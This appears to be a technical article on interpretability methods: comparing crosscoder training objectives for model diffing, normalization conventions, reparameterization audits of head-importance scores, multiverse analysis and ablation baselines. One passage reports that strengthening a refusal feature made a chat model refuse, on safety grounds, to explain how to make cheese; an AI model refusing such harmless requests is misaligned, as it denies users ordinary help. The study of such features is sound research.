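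### Why the same formula works with BatchTopK

A BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't penalize decoder length, so training gives an active feature's base decoder whatever length best rebuilds the base model's vector. This is the row where λ is 0 in the shrinkage example. For each batch of text, the crosscoder multiplies every activation by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths, keeps the largest products (an average of 100 per token here), and sets the other activations to zero. This limit also discourages decoupling, because the three-feature solution uses 120 of the limited activations and the two-feature solution uses 200.

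With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, and only one of the 134 was false. Some of this agreement between length and latent scaling follows from algebra. With squared error and no penalty, a fully trained base decoder equals the result of subtracting the other features' reconstruction and regressing the remainder on the feature's activation. The error ratio then equals the base length divided by the chat length, times the cosine between the two decoder vectors. If the relative norm difference is at least 0.9, the base length is at most a fifth of the chat length, so the error ratio can't exceed 0.2, the cutoff Minder and colleagues use. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent check.

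An experiment on the models' predictions provides better evidence. Minder and colleagues added the chat decoder vectors of a set of features, scaled by their activations, to the base model's stream vector and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much this reduced the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. For each crosscoder, they compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 features with the largest relative norm differences.

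Near the start of the responses, the top half of the BatchTopK features closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. But splitting the same L1 features by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK, and all the features together closed 78 percent of the gap in either crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned about as much about the difference between the models, but its decoder lengths didn't show which features represented that difference.

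With BatchTopK, the base length estimates how strongly the base model uses the feature's direction. The L1 penalty lowers that estimate by an amount that depends on λ and can exceed the quantity being estimated. The training objective can affect other readouts too. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper on crosscoders across layers, the feature with the largest input to an MLP neuron supplied 30 percent of the neuron's total input on average. Adding a penalty on the other features' inputs raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

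The 134 chat-only features from BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. Several concern refusals, including one for harmful requests and another for stereotypes. Others activate when the user says something false, tells a joke or asks for a summary. One activates strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?". About 40 percent of the features are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the harmful-request feature and asked how to make cheese, the chat model first refused on safety grounds, then gave some general information.

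They found similar problems with the L1 penalty in other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuning | L1 features at 0.9 or above | False | BatchTopK features at 0.9 or above | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

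The last two rows are strong evidence against the L1 readout but little evidence for BatchTopK, which had no false features there because it had no features above the cutoff.

### Changes that BatchTopK misses

BatchTopK also has a bias, toward features that both models share. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favors it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues chose the active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling.

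The bias is a bigger problem when fine-tuning changes the model only a little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as believing a false fact or giving reckless financial advice. They looked for features that matched the quirk and changed the model's behavior when strengthened or weakened. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders found such a feature in only four or five models (the paper gives both figures for one version). Their own method, which found one in all ten, adds a training term that makes the non-shared features predict the difference in activity between the original and fine-tuned models.

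A training objective that rewards differences between models could also produce false ones. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder lengths, measured as one model's share of the two lengths' sum, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a useful null distribution, but the test is easy because identical models have no differences to predict. A harder test would use two models fine-tuned on different samples of the same ordinary text.

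In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even between these models, the 500 features that leaned most toward Llama in a standard crosscoder had an average Llama share of 0.89, so they generally still had nonzero decoders for Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and fixed their decoders for the other model at zero. Because the design sets that length to zero, it can't be evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model. On artificial data with known answers, this approach recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false ones, including shared concepts assigned to one model.

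For a check that didn't use decoder lengths, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each feature's vector. They then strengthened the feature in both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The reserved features more often had effects that did not transfer.

### Created, or used in new places?

Even a correct zero for the base decoder doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the concept. Latent scaling depends only on tokens where the feature is active, so the base model might represent the same concept on other text, and fine-tuning might have changed only which text activates it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish this from a new concept. Some of their 109 matching pairs had nearly identical decoder vectors but were almost never strongly active on the same text,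 which suggests that the two models sometimes use one direction in different situations.

Kassem and colleagues found that some of these directions already have an effect in the base model. They fine-tuned one model on false documents saying that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model's answers correctly rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added the feature's vector to the model's activity. The base model's later layers could therefore already respond to the direction, although this doesn't show that the base model ever produces it on its own. The effect can also differ between the base and fine-tuned models. A feature from a model fine-tuned to prefer cats made the base model write more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

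Latent scaling can also make a shared concept look new. It tests for the concept only along the chat decoder vector, so it will miss the concept if the base model represents it along a very different vector.

### Which length to set to one

Ordinary sparse autoencoders and transcoders have one decoder vector per feature, so they have no second length to compare it with. If training penalized only the activation, it could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the activation and lengthening the decoder. The usual convention of unit-length decoders prevents this. Penalizing the activation times the decoder's length also prevents it, but leaves each feature's own length arbitrary, so comparing features requires first multiplying each activation by its decoder's length.

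Folding, like any rescaling of features, can reverse a ranking by virtual weight and a ranking by activation at the same time. Suppose features A and B connect to a later feature whose encoder vector has length one. A's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.6 with that encoder vector, and B's has a cosine of 0.5.

| | Activation | Decoder length | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 10 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
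| B, as trained | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| A, after folding | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| B, after folding | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Before folding, A has the larger activation and B has the larger virtual weight. Folding reverses both orderings but leaves the contributions unchanged.

The effect may be small in practice. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) treated ordinary MLP neurons as features and kept only the ten largest activations, with and without accounting for the lengths of the neurons' output vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, both versions explained 16.0 percent of the variance in the layer's output and scored 0.768 on detecting known concepts. These averages could still hide large changes for individual neurons.

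A crosscoder can't fold both of a feature's decoder lengths into its activation, because the two decoders share one activation. Setting both decoders to length one would give every feature a relative norm difference of 0.5, whatever the original lengths were. Scaling both by the same factor preserves the ratio of their lengths, so a researcher can fix either the sum of the lengths or the larger length.

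The ratio also depends on the scale of each model's stream vectors. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every stream vector without changing its direction, the chat decoders would be twice as long as the base decoders, and every feature would have a relative norm difference of 0.75. Minder and colleagues saw a milder effect in Gemma, where the chat model's longer vectors shifted the shared features toward the chat side. Dividing each model's vectors by their typical length before training would remove such an overall shift. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains crosscoders with both shared and separate output scales, and converts the decoder vectors back to the original units before matching features between training runs.

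The choice of normalization also affects results from crosscoders that span several layers of one model. Lindsey and colleagues normalized each layer's activations separately, then found that most features were strongest in one layer and weaker in earlier and later ones. Suppose a feature has normalized decoder lengths of 0.8 in layer 5 and 0.4 in layer 15, and residual stream vectors typically have lengths of 10 and 40 in those layers. In the original units, the feature's decoder lengths are 8 and 16, so its peak moves from layer 5 to layer 15. The normalized lengths are usually a better guide to the feature's effect, because the model normalizes the residual stream before each component reads it.

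## How can a researcher test whether a finding depends on normalization?

A change of units moved the peak of a crosscoder feature from layer 5 to layer 15, and a researcher who had computed only one version would have missed it. To catch this kind of dependence, a researcher can rewrite the model without changing its outputs and recompute the score, repeat the analysis under other reasonable normalizations, or remove part of the model and check which version of the score best predicted the damage.

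### Rewriting the model

Kim turned function-preserving reparameterizations into an audit. It tests gradient scores, which measure how fast the loss changes as the weights change, so they require text as well as weights. The same steps work for a weight-based readout:

1. Choose a change that preserves the model's function exactly, such as multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c.
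2. Apply it at several strengths, with a different c for each head. Kim uses factors from 0.5 to 2 (mild), 0.25 to 4 (medium) and 0.125 to 10 (aggressive).
3. Run both versions on the same inputs. If the logits differ by more than rounding error, the change was not exact and the run doesn't count.
4. Recompute the score, then compare the rankings and the top few items.
5. Compare any decision that depends on the ranking, such as which heads to delete.
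6. Repeat the comparison with a score that shouldn't change.

Step 2 uses a separate factor for each head because a shared factor would not change how the heads rank. Doubling every head's query matrix, for example, would double every query norm without changing their order, so the audit would not detect the problem.

Gradients change under this rescaling because the two matrices are multiplied together. After the key matrix shrinks by c, a small step in the query matrix has only 1/c of its former effect, while a step in the key matrix has c times its former effect. If q and k are the original sizes of the two gradients, the head's combined score is:

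score² = (q/c)² + (k · c)²

If head A has gradients of 3 and 4, and head B has gradients of 1 and 1, their scores are 5 and 1.4. Setting c to 6 for head B raises its score to 6.0, so it ranks first. Kim proves that, because the score has no upper limit, rescaling can put the heads in any order without changing the function, provided that no gradient is zero and each head can be rescaled separately. In one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, Kim exactly reversed the order of all 12 heads without moving any logit by more than 0.00001.

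Kim then used the aggressive factors in 66 audits of text classifiers, each covering one layer and one pair of matrices. The median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was 1/3. Two random sets of three heads out of 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average, so the rescaling typically left little of the original top three.

The largest difference was in ELECTRA, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18 percent accuracy. Kim ranked its 144 heads by gradient size and deleted the 22 lowest. When the ranking used the original weights, accuracy fell to 50.92 percent, about what guessing would give. When it used the rescaled weights, accuracy was 94.84 percent. The two sets of deleted heads had 18 in common, but the first included every head in the last layer, while the second left out two of them.

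Raw gradient size gave a very poor ranking on the original weights, and rescaling the weights happened to improve it.

This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and the factors were extreme. Balancing the paired matrices in the eight public models that Kim measured would take factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, and even the mild setting goes well beyond that range. The mild setting still had an effect. The average top-three overlap in DistilBERT was 0.79, and in a paraphrase classifier, deleting the two sets of heads led to accuracies 17.9 points apart. In a similar model tested on film reviews, the two sets also differed, but the accuracies were less than one point apart.

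The audit proves that the function doesn't determine the ranking, but it is much weaker evidence of how wrong the ranking is likely to be in an ordinary downloaded model. To estimate that, a researcher should compare the trained weights with a balanced version of the same weights, because balancing changes the weights much less than the audit does.

### Scores that pass the audit

Kim tests three remedies. One of them, balancing, rescales each pair of matrices until their norms are equal before computing the score. Head 2 from the earlier example had query and key norms of 3 and 2, or 6 and 1 after rescaling. Balancing makes both norms 2.45 in either case. Head 1's norms change from 4 and 1 to 2 and 2, so head 2 ranks higher whichever version the researcher started from.

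Another remedy is to multiply the norm of each matrix by the norm of its gradient. Doubling the matrix halves the gradient, so the product stays the same. The third is to remove each head in turn and measure how much the model's outputs change, which takes a separate run for each head. In all 66 audits, each remedy gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

Balancing and the norm-times-gradient score only account for scale. Mixing a head's query dimensions with an invertible matrix can change both results. Kim derives another gradient score that stays the same under mixing because it depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. For a weight-based readout, the simple equivalent is to score the QK or OV product.

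A stable score can still be a bad one. In the ELECTRA test, balancing made the two sets of deleted heads identical, but Kim notes that this doesn't guarantee those heads are good ones to delete.

Rewriting the model also can't help a researcher choose between two scores if it changes neither score's ranking. Once the unembedding is centered, none of the changes discussed so far affects how tokens rank by their dot product with a feature or by their cosine with it, but the two rankings can still differ from each other.

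### Running every defensible analysis

Social scientists can test the effect of choices like these with multiverse analysis, which Steegen et al. (2016) proposed. Researchers run the same analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce, then report all the results.

One published paper claimed that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the next period, who counts as single and whom to exclude. A reanalysis combined the reasonable options into 120 versions of the data from the paper's first study. The published version had a p-value of 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance, but only 7 of the 120 versions were significant.

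Knowing which versions of an analysis give a significant result can be more useful than knowing how many do. In a second study, about half of the 210 versions showed a significant effect on social attitudes. The effect was significant in nearly all the versions that counted women dating one partner as single, and in none that counted them as being in a relationship. The finding depended on how researchers classified one ambiguous questionnaire answer, and a better question could remove that ambiguity. Steegen et al. call this kind of fix deflating the multiverse.

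Specification-curve analysis is a similar method that plots the estimates from all the versions in order of size, shows which choices produced each one, and tests whether the estimates as a whole are stronger than chance would produce. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the general approach to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithm works best depend heavily on the learning rate.

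The main objection is that these methods give bad choices the same weight as good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that five decisions with two options each produce 32 analyses. If one option is better in each case, only one of the 32 is fully justified, and its result can be hard to see among the other 31. One of their examples is a study of teenagers' well-being that used more than 15,000 shortened versions of a questionnaire, although a single item had a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for all 25.

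Steegen et al. acknowledged that listing the reasonable options is subjective and that some may be better than others. Del Giudice and Gangestad want researchers to classify each decision before running the analysis. They recommend including all the options if there is good reason to think they are equivalent, and leaving out the others if one is clearly better. If nobody knows which is the case, they consider the analysis worth running, but only as exploration.

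The three-token example shows why this sorting matters. Token A ranked first by dot product, with or without centering, B ranked first by cosine, and C ranked first by cosine after centering. Counting first places would give A two out of four, but those two are the same result. The remaining scores measure different things, so averaging their ranks would not give a useful measure of any of them.

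The model's architecture deflates much of the multiverse, because it rules out options such as ignoring the gains or centering the stream's coordinates in an RMSNorm model. The list of decisions is then usually short:

| Decision | What to do |
|---|---|
| Fold the gains or not | fold them; leave the other version out |
| Center the unembedding, for one feature's signed dot products | either; count the result once |
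| Dot product or cosine | report both, labelled with the question each one answers |
| Which rare tokens to exclude, where to set a cutoff | try several and report what changes |
| Which text to use for activations | try several and report what changes |

*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between people who use a multiverse to summarize the estimates and those who use it to learn which choices matter, and argues that the usual charts serve the second group badly. For a readout, the second use is clearly better, because a reader learns far more from "the list changes only if rare tokens are included" than from "the token ranked first in 60 percent of analyses".

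### Removing a component

Comparing analyses reveals whether they disagree, but not which one is right. For some questions, a researcher can find out with an experiment. The researcher computes each candidate score for a set of components, removes the components one at a time, and checks which score best predicted the change in the outputs.

This comparison is fair only if the scores are meant to predict that change. With the final normalization scale frozen, a feature's direct effect on a logit equals its activation times the folded dot product, divided by the scale, so the dot product predicts this effect better than cosine by construction. The experiment becomes informative when the later layers and the scale are free to respond. Even then, better predictions from the dot product wouldn't make cosine a worse way to label what the feature is about.

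The researcher should also control for length, because removing a long vector usually changes the outputs more than removing a short one, whatever their directions. To find out whether a feature's direction matters, the researcher should compare the feature with others that add vectors of the same length on the same text. This length is the activation times the decoder length. Liu and Deng matched only the decoder length.

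Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows another way that ablating (removing) a component can go wrong. Huang found existing code that was supposed to ablate an attention head by zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers that the attention layer outputs. The output matrix has already mixed all the heads together by that point, so the code deleted an arbitrary slice of the residual stream's coordinates. The correct method zeroes the head's own numbers before the output matrix is applied. Huang compared the two methods in GPT-2 small on a task that requires copying the fourth word of a repeated sequence. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

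How a researcher measures damage also matters. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison. Its accuracy on arithmetic couldn't fall any further, and its accuracy on copying could stay near 100 percent even if the model became much less confident. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy doesn't.

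With these problems fixed, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five worsened performance by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen five in either comparison.

That is solid evidence that these heads matter for the task, but not that they do the copying. Removing them affected copying more than arithmetic, but removing random heads fairly often produced as large a difference (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger run). Three of the five are also in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which need the output of a head in an earlier layer. Removing these five heads may simply damage the model's performance on everything.

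### What to put in its place

Ablation also requires choosing a baseline, because some value has to replace the removed output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input chosen at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

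Suppose head 1 adds either 10 or 12 to a logit, head 2 adds either −3 or 3, and each value is equally likely. The table gives the average squared change in the logit after ablation.

| Replacement | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 122 | 9 |
| Average output | 1 | 9 |
| Output on a random input | 2 | 18 |

Head 1 looks far more important than head 2 under zero ablation, but less important under the other two methods. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Head 1 mostly adds a constant 11. That constant should count if the researcher wants to know the head's total contribution, but not if they want to know only what it contributes about the particular input.

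In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Ablation deletes the information a component carried, but the replacement value can also give the rest of the model misleading information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least harm.

They compared the methods on the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as using zeros, 33 percent as much as using the average and 18 percent as much as using a resampled output, so most of the damage measured by the other methods was spoofing. They also compared each method's ranking of components with that of a more careful test, which swaps in the component's output on the same sentence with different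 names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeros, 0.83 for the average and for resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. The definition of the best constant guarantees the lower damage, so the agreement with the careful test is the better argument for their method.

Conclusions can also depend on the replacement values used in ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits perform better on the band of inputs used to find them than on others. With resampled values, there was a small, statistically significant advantage in every model. With averages, the advantage was not significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

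Conclusions based on larger effects seem less likely to depend on what replaces the ablated heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6 percent when they were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 percent when they were replaced with averages. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent. An intervention meant to decide between two normalizations is worth repeating with at least one other replacement, because a narrow win that depends on the replacement can't settle the choice.

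### Testing one token list

Suppose a transcoder feature seems to promote the names of months. The model uses RMSNorm and has a separate unembedding, and the feature's decoder vector has length one. A researcher folds the gains, centers the unembedding and gets these scores for five tokens. The last column shows how much each token's logit falls, relative to the average token's, when the researcher removes the feature while the model reads text that activates it.

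| Token | Length of token vector | Cosine | Dot product | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a glitch token | 5.0 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| April | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| June | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| monthly | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| calendar | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

A researcher can first rescale the feature in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged, then check whether the finding still holds. Doubling the feature's activation and halving its decoder vector halves all the dot products but keeps their order. The ranking of tokens therefore passes the test, but a rule such as "keep tokens above 0.6" fails, because it keeps three tokens before the change and none after it. The dot products are meaningful only when reported with the convention that the decoder vector has length one.

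The researcher can next vary the choices that the model doesn't determine, which are whether to use dot product or cosine and whether to drop glitch tokens. The combinations give four ranked lists. April and June are in the top three of every list, but the top token is the glitch token, April or "monthly", depending on the list. The lists therefore support the claim that this feature promotes months, but not the claim that it promotes April most.

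The researcher then compares both scores with the results of the removal experiment. Zero is a sensible replacement here because the feature is inactive, and so already at zero, on most text. The fall in logits has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the dot products and −0.3 with the cosines. Five tokens are far too few to conclude anything, but a real test would make the same comparison with thousands. June's logit fell more than April's although its dot product is smaller, so the later layers or the normalization must have an effect that the direct score leaves out.

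The glitch token's logit does depend on the feature, but a rise of 1.7 only takes the token's probability from one in a billion to about five in a billion. A researcher interested in predictions can therefore leave the token out of the list, as long as they note the omission in the caption.

The control removes other features whose added vectors have a similar length. Since all the decoders have length one, these are features with similar activations on the same text. If removing them lowers April's logit by about 0.1, the original feature's direction explains its effect. If removing them lowers it by 1.4, any feature with a similar activation would have had nearly the same effect.

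With all this done, the list needs only a few lines of explanation:

| What to report | For this feature |
|---|---|
| Weights | gains folded, unembedding centered, name and version of the software |
| Score | dot product, decoder length one |
| Tokens | whole vocabulary; one glitch token removed from first place |
| What depends on the choices | first place; April and June stay in the top three |
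| Removal | activation set to zero, on which text, fall in logit relative to the average token |
| Control | features with similar activations on the same text, and how many |

The software version belongs there because default settings change, as they did in TransformerLens 3.0. For a dictionary of 16,000 features, computing both scores for every feature takes little compute, but running the removal experiment on all of them is impractical. Researchers can limit that experiment to a random sample, plus any feature the paper's argument depends on. The sample has to be random because features picked for their tidy token lists are the most likely to pass.
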